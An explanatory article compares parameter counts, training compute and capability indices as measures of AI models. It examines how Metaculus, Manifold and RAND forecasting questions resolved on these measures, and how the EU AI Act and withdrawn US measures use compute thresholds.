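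Reinforcement learning often also needs a reward model, a separate model that grades answers. To build one, a developer may have to generate and assess millions of responses. OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For Kimi K2, Moonshot had models create entire practice environments, including tools, tasks and grading rules.

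Epoch AI's estimates include the compute used for pre-training and post-training but not for supporting work such as generating synthetic data. Laws differ on whether to count this work. A rule that counts it would capture more of the effort behind a model, but outsiders would find it harder to apply because the work may take place months earlier on other machines.

### Inference and tools

Training compute is fixed once training ends, but the model's performance can still improve. Users can let it reason for longer, run it several times and choose the best answer, or connect it to a search engine and a program that runs code. A model that writes ten times as many tokens before answering does roughly ten times as much computation on the question. According to the joint article, OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product,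 also improves on the underlying model by giving it access to files, databases and other software.

Inference is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about three. A customer with a fixed budget can therefore buy more reasoning each year from models of the same quality.

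The number of tokens a model writes is, by itself, a poor measure of ability. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher on a programming index than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using a third as many tokens. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra, so the cost per task was about the same.

Analysts can instead estimate how much work the available chips can do when running models. This inference capacity is measured for a company or the world rather than for a single model. It isn't exactly proportional to FLOP/s, because a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes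 estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research and for inference, including rented chips.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's training compute had grown about 100-fold with each full GPT generation. But Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

The training compute totals for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are not public, but they can be roughly estimated. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, which would be 2 × 10^26 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and if GPT-5 used a fifth of that, its total would be 10^26 FLOP. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 1.60 for GPT-4.

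These scores don't support GPT-4.5's reputation as a failure of scaling. With k at 0.168, ten times the compute should add about 0.39 to a model's capability, and GPT-4.5 gained 0.49 over GPT-4. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models of different sizes and also found GPT-4.5 on or above the trend.

GPT-4.5 disappointed because rivals had found ways to improve their models with less compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 then gained another 0.56 with less compute. By the same formula, getting that gain from scale alone would have taken about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute, or from 16 to more than 100 times, depending on which Llama family k is taken from.

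Epoch AI attributes the change to reasoning post-training, which it thinks allowed developers to cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its hypothetical example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, and the new techniques could match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments, more post-training data and more time, while competitors were already ahead in programming.

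The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably exceed GPT-4.5's training compute, and estimates so far support this. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that GPT-6 Astra had the highest training compute in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twice the figure for Grok 4 and almost five times the rough figure for GPT-4.5. When Astra was released in September 2026, it also led the ECI. Lee gives it a score of 166, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

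This is weaker evidence for compute than it looks. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. None of the seven models with the highest estimates comes from Anthropic, but Anthropic's runs aren't necessarily smaller. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, speculates that Claude Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would put it ahead of Astra. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* also lists benchmark scores among the sources of the database's compute figures, and figures derived from such scores can't count as evidence here.

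### Capability indices

The main alternative is to measure ability directly. Single benchmarks do this badly over long periods because they tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The best models then get nearly everything right, so the test no longer separates them. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reported that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar puzzles.

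The ECI gets around this by linking easy and hard benchmarks through the models that have taken both. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI fits capability, difficulty and slope to the test results together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The index uses no compute data, so analysts can compare it with compute without assuming a link between them.

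The formula also shows how saturation makes models harder to tell apart. ARC-AGI, an older benchmark, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Two models at 145 and 147 points should score about 48% and 58% on it. Models at 164 and 166, the levels of Fable 5.1 and Astra, should score 98.0% and 98.7%, a difference that a few ambiguous questions could hide. Epoch AI rates a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so the index depends on a steady supply of harder tests.

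There is good evidence that the index measures something real. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores track the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). But a single score doesn't show differences between skills. Fable 5.1 scored below Astra overall but above it in software engineering, by 167 to 164. Indices can also rank the same models differently. Artificial Analysis's general index, which combines a different set of tests, put Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1.

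Developers can influence benchmark scores by publishing only their best results, which Epoch AI counters by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards. They can also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which is harder to correct for. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more. If they do, its index understates how far those models trail closed ones.

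Even a legitimate high score may not carry over to ordinary work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own staff, and none met its standard for an employee, according to a summary on its *Publications* page. Two of the six, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of the ECI.

### The case for compute

One advantage of training compute is that a developer knows the approximate total before the model exists, because it must reserve chips and plan a budget before a large run. Benchmark scores come only after training, and an index needs several of them. A model's ECI score can also change when Epoch AI adds new models or tests, even if the model's own results stay the same. Its training compute figure changes only if someone corrects the estimate or the counting rule.

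The joint article sets out most of compute's weaknesses as a measure, but still predicts that the most capable models will come from the developers that spend the most on compute. Recent spending is consistent with this. Anthropic, whose models compete with OpenAI's for first place, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Companies that can pay for so much compute can also hire the best researchers and buy the best data, so compute may not fully explain why their models are more capable.

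Using more training compute doesn't guarantee a leading model, either. Epoch AI notes that Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating the best models from rival companies. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 stayed below that level. Compute is therefore more useful for identifying a group of models that deserve a closer look than for ranking the models within it.

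| Measure | What it shows | When it is known | How developers can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Total: memory needed to run the model. Active: computation per token. | When the developer settles the design; outsiders can count them exactly only for open-weight models | Add idle experts, table rows or copied layers |
| Training compute | Scale of the final training run | Roughly before training, for the developer; usually after release, for outsiders | Quote peak speed to raise it; leave out teacher models, synthetic data or experiments to lower it |
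| Inference capacity | How much AI work a company or country can run | At any time, from estimates of chips and data centres | Count planned or idle chips; quote FLOP/s when memory is the limit |
| Benchmark scores and indices | Performance on the chosen tests | After training, once enough results exist | Train for the tests, publish only good results, or allow extra reasoning and tools |

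## Writing forecasting questions about parameters and compute

A forecasting question uses a measure to decide which forecasters were right. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions and earn scores for accuracy, settles, or "resolves", each question by criteria written in advance. If the criteria refer to total parameters, forecasters have to predict how large a network someone will store. If they refer to training compute, forecasters have to predict how much computation someone will use to train a model and whether outsiders will be able to estimate it.

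### The 100-trillion-parameter question

Barnett (2020) opened a Metaculus question in February 2020 titled *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* The largest language models then had about 17 billion parameters, so the threshold was almost 6,000 times higher. Metaculus resolved the question as Yes on 28 March 2022, nearly four years before the deadline.

Metaculus does not appear to have explained why the question resolved Yes. A commentator attributed the result to BaGuaLu, a supercomputer project with a 174-trillion-parameter configuration. The timing fits, because the BaGuaLu paper came out that month. Another candidate is Persia, Kuaishou's system for training recommender models, which had run with up to 100 trillion parameters in 2021. But at those sizes BaGuaLu was tested only for speed and Persia only for capacity, so either one supports a Yes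 only if "trained" is read generously.

The question also left the amount of training almost completely open. A dense model with 100 trillion parameters would take 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train on as much text as GPT-3. BaGuaLu's sparse configuration would take about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP on the same text, 50,000 times less, and a speed test needs only a small part of that. Some forecasters may have expected a training run hundreds of times larger than GPT-3's, and others a supercomputer running a sparse model with most of its parameters inactive for any given token, but Metaculus counted both groups as correct.

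Two years later, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, were still arguing about the same milestone. The market *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists* had a deadline at the end of 2025. One commenter said the largest publicly known model was Alibaba's M6-10T, with 10 trillion parameters. About a year and a half before the deadline, another asked why anyone thought 100 trillion was feasible.

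Traders also found ways to reach 100 trillion parameters with little or no training. One asked about merging 1,400 Llama 2 models into a mixture of experts that uses two at a time, then training the result "for a little bit". Another participant, apparently the market's creator, replied that this would count if the total reached 100 trillion. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, so 1,400 copies would total 98 trillion, and 29 more would pass the threshold. Someone else pointed out that a model exists as soon as its parameters have their starting values, before any training. One trader bet on No anyway, arguing that 100 trillion parameters were too many for anyone to store as a joke.

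### Requiring a dense model

A stricter version with the same deadline, Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), opened in January 2023. Forecasters gave it a 28% chance at one point and 15% in late 2025. It was due to resolve on 1 January 2026, but it is unclear whether Metaculus has resolved it. No publicly known dense model is close to the threshold, so the answer should be No.

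The word "dense" rules out idle experts but still doesn't set a minimum amount of training. Suppose a developer built a dense model of this size and trained it for a single step on a million tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^12) × 10^6 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

If a question asks only whether someone will train a model with 100 trillion parameters, two runs whose compute differs by a factor of two billion could both count as a Yes. Training such a model on one million tokens would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, about a five-hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. Training it at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would take 2 quadrillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, about 1,300 times the highest estimate for any model so far.

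An older question, Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model* (2020), has the same problem and is still open. It covers models trained before 2030, and its median forecast is about one quadrillion parameters. The middle half of the forecasts, as shown beside Barnett's question, runs from 190 trillion to 7 quadrillion. Since 190 trillion is just above BaGuaLu's 174 trillion, many forecasters may have taken BaGuaLu as the existing record. Someone who counted only models in practical use would start from a few trillion.

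### Unpublished and misleading counts

Even a clear definition doesn't help if the developer keeps the number secret. Beck (2022) opened the question *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have* on Metaculus in December 2022. The median of 70 forecasters was 1.765 trillion, close to the 1.8 trillion that Manifold traders were quoting as fact. OpenAI never published the count, and Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous in January 2025.

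Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* can stay open until 2030, which allows time for a secret parameter count to become public. Its creator accepts a figure from OpenAI, Microsoft, their current or former executives, or employees who worked directly on the model. A journalist's report also counts if the information clearly comes from one of these sources. Traders have put the chance of Yes at 93%.

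When a trader in a prediction market on GPT-5's parameter count asked how to count the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, the market's creator replied that whoever reported the number would decide. If GPT-5 had 1.5 trillion total parameters and 100 billion active ones, an employee could truthfully report either number, and the market's resolution would depend on which one they reported.

The creator of the 100-trillion market planned to poll researchers at leading laboratories rather than wait for a disclosure. But outside estimates can differ too much to settle a question, as Li's attempts to infer GPT-5.5's size from its knowledge showed. Benjamin and Lawrence, who reanalysed Li's work, also noted that the original method estimated 110 billion parameters for Grok-4.20 when it answered directly and 540 billion when it reasoned first, though reasoning does not add parameters to a model.

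Forecasters did badly on Wu Dao, the Beijing Academy's series of models, even though a parameter count was available. Metaculus' *How many parameters will the latest version of the Chinese Wu Dao* (2022) drew 39 forecasters, whose median forecast was 4,431 billion. The answer was 1,750 billion, the same number the academy had announced nine months before the question opened. The community scored −27.9 on a scale where spreading probability evenly over the range scores 0.

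These forecasters seem to have extrapolated a trend toward higher parameter counts that was ending. The Tsinghua group behind Wu Dao had already turned to GLM-130B, a far smaller dense model that does more computation per token. A forecaster who correctly expected the group to put more computation into its next large model could still have lost points by predicting a higher parameter count.

### Excluding useless models

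*Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025), another Manifold market, avoids the disclosure problem because anyone can count the parameters in published files. Its creator specified total parameters and excluded "exceedingly large but useless models". An upload of 100 trillion random numbers, for example, would not count, because only "pretty good" models do.

This closes the obvious loophole, but someone now has to judge a model's quality. That is easy if its parameters are random numbers, but it would have been hard for M6-10T if Alibaba had released it for download, because Lin and colleagues left open how well it performed practical tasks. Traders would have had to guess the question creator's opinion of the model as well as its size.

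A minimum benchmark score would make the test more objective, as long as the benchmark did not saturate before the deadline. A minimum amount of training compute would also exclude untrained models, but a parameter question that requires a compute estimate is much less simple.

### A question about 10^27 FLOP

How a compute question resolves also depends heavily on its rules. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting programme of the American research organisation RAND, published *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). The question concerned models trained with at least 10^27 FLOP and published before June 2027. When it opened in September 2025, the highest estimate of a model's training compute was 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4.

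RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reports that in December 2025 the crowd gave an American developer an 81% chance of reaching the threshold and a developer from another country a 55% chance. The 81% forecast was reasonable given past trends. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. At that rate, compute doubles about every six months, and the record would have risen from Grok 4's level to 10^27 FLOP in early 2026. Growth was slower, and in early December 2026 the highest estimate was 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

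The initiative published detailed rules:

- A developer's direct statement outranks Epoch AI's estimate.
- Epoch AI's confidence ratings make no difference.
- If a developer discloses nothing, the administrators wait for Epoch AI's estimate.
- If there is no developer statement and Epoch AI has stopped making estimates, the administrators consult experts or other research organisations.
- If new information shows that a model published before the question opened had already reached 10^27 FLOP, the administrators void the question.

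The rules reasonably give priority to developers' statements, since developers know their own training runs best, but don't require developers to explain how they calculated their compute figures. A developer that wanted to be first past 10^27 FLOP could multiply its chip-hours by an advertised peak speed, and the inflated result would take priority over a better estimate.

A developer's statement may also be too vague to resolve a forecasting question. *backslashN's Shortform* (December 2026) discussed a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. A commenter pointed out that "most" allows for the largest models to have taken more. A forecaster can therefore learn something about Anthropic's typical model from the statement, but not whether any model released that year passed 10^27 FLOP.

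Ignoring the confidence ratings avoids disputes but makes close results depend partly on luck. The compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 6% below the threshold of 10^27 FLOP. Even Epoch AI's most confident estimates have a 90% interval that extends a factor of 3 in either direction. With an interval that wide, and if errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 46% chance that Astra used 10^27 FLOP or more. Under the rules, its estimate still counts as a miss, but an upward revision of 7% would change the result to Yes.

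The rules for undisclosed compute have a gap. Epoch AI has no compute figure for many of the newest leading models, but the administrators turn to other experts only if Epoch AI stops making estimates altogether. If Epoch AI keeps making estimates but never produces one for the model in question, the administrators could wait indefinitely.

The voiding rule prevents forecasters from earning points on an event that had already happened when the question opened. But under this rule, a disclosure about a model from August 2025 could void every forecast, including those based on a later model that clearly passed the threshold.

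The programme closed before the deadline, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative site is now a read-only archive. It published 409 questions and scored 298. No public estimate has reached 10^27 FLOP, so this question is probably one of the 111 that were never scored.

### An annulled question about 10^26 FLOP

A compute question can also fail because it relies on the wrong authority to decide the outcome. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a deadline of 2026. The forecast stood at 90% on 20 January 2025, when Metaculus annulled the question and therefore scored nobody.

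Metaculus does not appear to have given an official reason for the annulment, but the date suggests that it was because President Trump had rescinded the 2023 executive order on AI (Frazier, 2025, *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*). That order had required developers to report training above 10^26 FLOP to the government. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), as Yes on the same day as the annulment. A further order, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one. The government no longer had a clear process for deciding that a model had passed the threshold.

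In February 2025, weeks after the annulment, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A question that relied on Epoch AI's estimate would have resolved as Yes.

### Comparing groups of countries

Some questions compare countries by compute. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2030, what will be the difference (in FLOP)* (2025) asks by how many FLOP the largest model from a non-authoritarian country will exceed the largest from an authoritarian one. The median forecast was 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in January 2025, before Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra existed. It had barely changed by June 2026, when it was listed as 3.6 × 10^25 among the similar questions beside Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*.

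This forecast is hard to reconcile with the training compute of current models. If GPT-6 Astra were still the largest model from a non-authoritarian country in 2030, a lead of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would mean that the largest model from an authoritarian country had used 96% as much compute. If the leading model were larger, that percentage would be even higher. Some forecasters may expect near parity, but others may not have updated estimates that looked large in early 2025.

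Ratios are better than differences for comparing quantities that grow several-fold a year. If one side trains with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the other with 10^26, the difference is 10^26 and the ratio is 2. If both then increase their compute a hundredfold, the difference grows a hundredfold, but the ratio stays at 2. The question's range also ends at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about half of Astra's compute, so it doesn't distinguish between larger differences. Resolving the question would require deciding which countries are authoritarian in 2030.

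A question can instead measure the lag in time. Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) asked when a Chinese developer would follow, and the median forecast was 11.6 months. A lag in months is easier to interpret, but errors in the compute estimates become errors in the dates. With compute growing 4.3-fold a year, an estimate off by a factor of 3 can move the crossing date by about nine months, most of the lag that forecasters expected. The question closed to new forecasts in January 2025 and then awaited resolution.

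### Rewriting the 100-trillion question

With hindsight, Barnett's question can be rewritten in terms of compute and tested against what happened. The natural threshold is the 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP that a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would need on GPT-3's amount of text, rounded here to 2 × 10^26. The new question could read: *By 1 January 2027, will Epoch AI estimate that a model released before 2026 took at least 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train?*

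| Point to settle | Rule in the rewritten question |
|---|---|
| One run | All training that led to the released parameters, including training inherited from an earlier model. Each stretch of training counts once. Failed attempts and experiments do not count. |
| Stages | Pre-training and post-training, including answers generated during reinforcement learning. Teacher models and synthetic data do not count. |
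| Who estimates | Epoch AI, by its definitions on the day the question opens. A developer's figure takes priority only if it comes with enough detail to check. A named second organisation takes over if Epoch AI stops. |
| Error | A central estimate of at least 4 × 10^26 FLOP resolves the question as Yes at once. A lower one waits until 1 January 2027, when any central estimate of at least 2 × 10^26 is enough. |
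| No disclosure | A model without a developer's figure or an outside estimate by 1 January 2027 does not count. If no model qualifies, the answer is No. |

The first rule deals with the merged Llama models. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule of six. Counting that compute again for each of 1,400 copies gives 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the threshold, though Meta did the work only once. An older question, Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), refers to "an AI experiment", which could mean one run or a whole series.

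The question should cover the same training stages as the estimator, because otherwise the estimate can't be used to answer it. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces Epoch AI's definition, which covers pre-training and fine-tuning and does not adjust for numerical precision. The definition does not mention answers generated during reinforcement learning, so the rewritten question covers them explicitly. Generating them can add a third or more to that stage's computation.

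Fixing the definitions on the day a question opens prevents them from changing before it resolves. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records such changes, including a new definition of its confidence field. The threshold also needs clear notation. One Metaculus question lists a level of "10e26" FLOP, which means 10^27 in standard notation but could easily be misread as 10^26.

Two models released in 2025 show how the rule on error would work. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February, and a rough estimate of its training compute is 2 × 10^26 FLOP, right at the threshold. Under the rewritten rules, an estimate that close would not have resolved the question immediately. Grok 4, released in July, has an estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is high enough to resolve the question Yes immediately. If the 90% interval on that estimate is a factor of 3 either way, the chance that Grok 4 passed the threshold is about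 91%. If it is a factor of 10, the chance is about 74%. A stricter question writer could require a larger margin, but the question would then take longer to resolve.

The rewritten question would therefore have resolved Yes in 2025 because of a commercial model, three years after Metaculus resolved the original.

A drawback of the disclosure rule is that a developer could train a much larger model in secret and the question would still resolve No. Forecasters would have to consider what companies are likely to disclose as well as what they are likely to train. The wording at least makes this clear, because the question is about what Epoch AI will estimate. Voiding the question whenever a developer doesn't disclose its training compute would be worse, because leading developers now rarely disclose it, and few questions would resolve.

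### When to ask about parameters

A parameter question suits a forecaster who wants to know about the network itself. A hospital that plans to run an open-weight model on its own computers should ask about total parameters, because it needs to know how much memory to buy. A company that expects heavy use might ask about active parameters instead. Someone interested in supercomputers could ask how large a network a machine can hold and update, and BaGuaLu's speed test would be a valid answer to that question.

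Questions about parameter counts work best for open-weight models, because anyone can check the answer from the files. The Manifold market on open-weight models comes close to a good design because it specifies total parameters and a clear date. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, came out just too late to count. A question writer could improve the market's wording by replacing "pretty good" with a minimum score on a named benchmark, measured by an independent tester, and by stating whether n-gram tables count towards the total, since including them can raise it by more than a third.

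## Laws that use compute thresholds

A compute threshold lets a government sort AI models before anyone has tested them. The developer estimates how many operations a model will take to train. If the total is higher than the number set in the law, the developer takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing for dangerous abilities and reporting accidents. The European Union uses 10^25 FLOP for its strictest rules on AI models. Two American federal measures used 10^26 before the Trump administration withdrew them, and California and New York now use that number in state law.

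### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can competently do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, the chapter has applied to providers, the companies that put these models on the EU market under their own name. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information about the model to businesses that build on it, but providers of free, open-source models are largely exempt from these two duties.

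The Act sets no compute threshold for deciding which models are general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set one at 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's training compute, for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines allow exceptions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

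Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a risk that comes with the most advanced abilities and could significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the current text, lists what the provider must then do:

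- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware against attack

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. If the first estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total for as long as it develops the model, because later post-training can raise the total above the threshold.

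The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and should not be classified as posing systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Benchmark results can support its argument, but safeguards cannot, because in the Commission's view a model that needs them still poses a systemic risk. The Commission also expects the standard of "most advanced" to rise over time, so the provider of a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP should have a stronger case each year.

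The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

### Where the Act still mentions parameters

The Act refers to parameter counts in several places, but none sets a legal limit. Recital 98, part of the explanatory text before the articles, describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designating a model, starting with the number of parameters. The others are the size or quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, reach among businesses, and the number of users. Annex XI requires providers to record the parameter count in their technical documentation.

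The Commission derived its threshold of 10^23 FLOP from the recital by estimating how much compute developers typically use to train a model of about a billion parameters. It listed eight example models. The smallest, with 600 million parameters, is above the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while the largest, with 3.8 billion, is below it at 7.5 × 10^22.

The recital's parameter count and the guidelines' compute threshold can give different results for the same model. Alibaba's M6-10T had 10,000 times as many parameters as the recital mentions, but its estimated training compute was about a twentieth of 10^23 FLOP, so it probably would not have been a general-purpose model by the Commission's criterion.

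### What a provider counts

Under the guidelines, a provider checking a model against the 10^23 threshold counts only computation that directly adjusts the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts all computation that contributed to the model's abilities, apart from a list of exceptions.

The main addition to the count is the computation used to generate synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples of training text and keeps the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. This doesn't apply to publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other text on the web. When a developer merges models, it must add up the computation used to train each one. A model made from three that each took 4 × 10^24 FLOP therefore starts with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is already above the threshold.

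Providers can leave out the compute used for safety tests, exploratory research, training reward models, training a teacher model used for distillation, and repeating forward passes to save memory. The table applies these rules to a hypothetical project. Its last column counts only pre-training and post-training, which Epoch AI and its co-authors at Google DeepMind call the standard approach.

| Part of the project | Compute, in 10^24 FLOP | EU guidelines | Pre-training plus post-training |
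|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Post-training | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Writing private synthetic data | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Repeated forward passes | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Training a reward model | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Training the teacher model | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 63.3 | 10.5 | 8.5 |

The developer in this example would have to notify the Commission, even though an outside database using the standard approach would list the model below 10^25 FLOP. Counting the teacher model's compute would raise the total sixfold.

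Providers may estimate their compute from chips or from operations, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25. The guidelines use total parameters in the rule of six, but only for dense models. Using total parameters for a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 would put it well over the threshold, though its actual training compute is about a third of the threshold.

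### Modified models

Companies often train someone else's model further, but the Commission treats them as providers of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If a company doesn't know and can't estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other.

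Fireworks retrained Kimi K3, and how much training it could do before becoming the provider of a new model depends on that classification. K3 takes about 6.2 × 10^11 FLOP per training token, so Moonshot would have passed 10^25 FLOP after 16 trillion tokens. Assuming Fireworks can't estimate K3's compute, its limit would be about 5 trillion more tokens if K3 has systemic risk and about 50 billion if it does not.

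The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same additional text takes more compute for a larger model. It acknowledged that few modifications would use a third of the original model's compute, but smaller modifications can still have large effects. The reinforcement learning that made DeepSeek's R1-Zero much better at contest mathematics used about a fifth of the base model's compute, so an outside company could have done it without reaching the limit.

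A developer that modifies its own model can't use this allowance. The Commission counts everything the developer does after the start of the main pre-training run as part of the same model, whether before or after release, and renaming the model doesn't reset the compute total.

### The Digital Omnibus and enforcement

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law intended to simplify it. The 10^25 threshold appears to be unchanged. It had applied for almost a year, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide that lists eleven changes, states that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026) gives the Commission new powers to adjust details of the rules, but none of these powers concerns compute. The best-known change, a delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems, affects a different part of the Act.

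The Omnibus made a smaller change to the chapter on models, removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice general legal validity across the EU. Providers can still follow an approved code to show that they comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet asked for formal technical standards for general-purpose models, so the code remains the main practical guide.

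The European Commission gained its enforcement powers under the EU AI Act on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

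### Two withdrawn federal measures

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report their plans for training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because the government worried about biological weapons. President Trump later rescinded the order.

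The order also covered computing clusters with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips reach that speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Such a cluster would need about 12 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, or a month at 40% utilisation.

This order also used parameter counts. Its reporting rules concerned "dual-use foundation models", defined as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, broad training data, and abilities that could seriously threaten security. A developer could easily reach the parameter count by adding experts that sit idle, but doing so would not help the model reach the threshold of 10^26 operations.

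The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, used a threshold of 10^26 training operations to define "controlled models". Companies would have needed a licence to export the parameters of such a model to many countries, unless the model was open-weight. The framework also restricted chip exports. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, just before companies would have had to comply with most of it.

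### State laws and revenue tests

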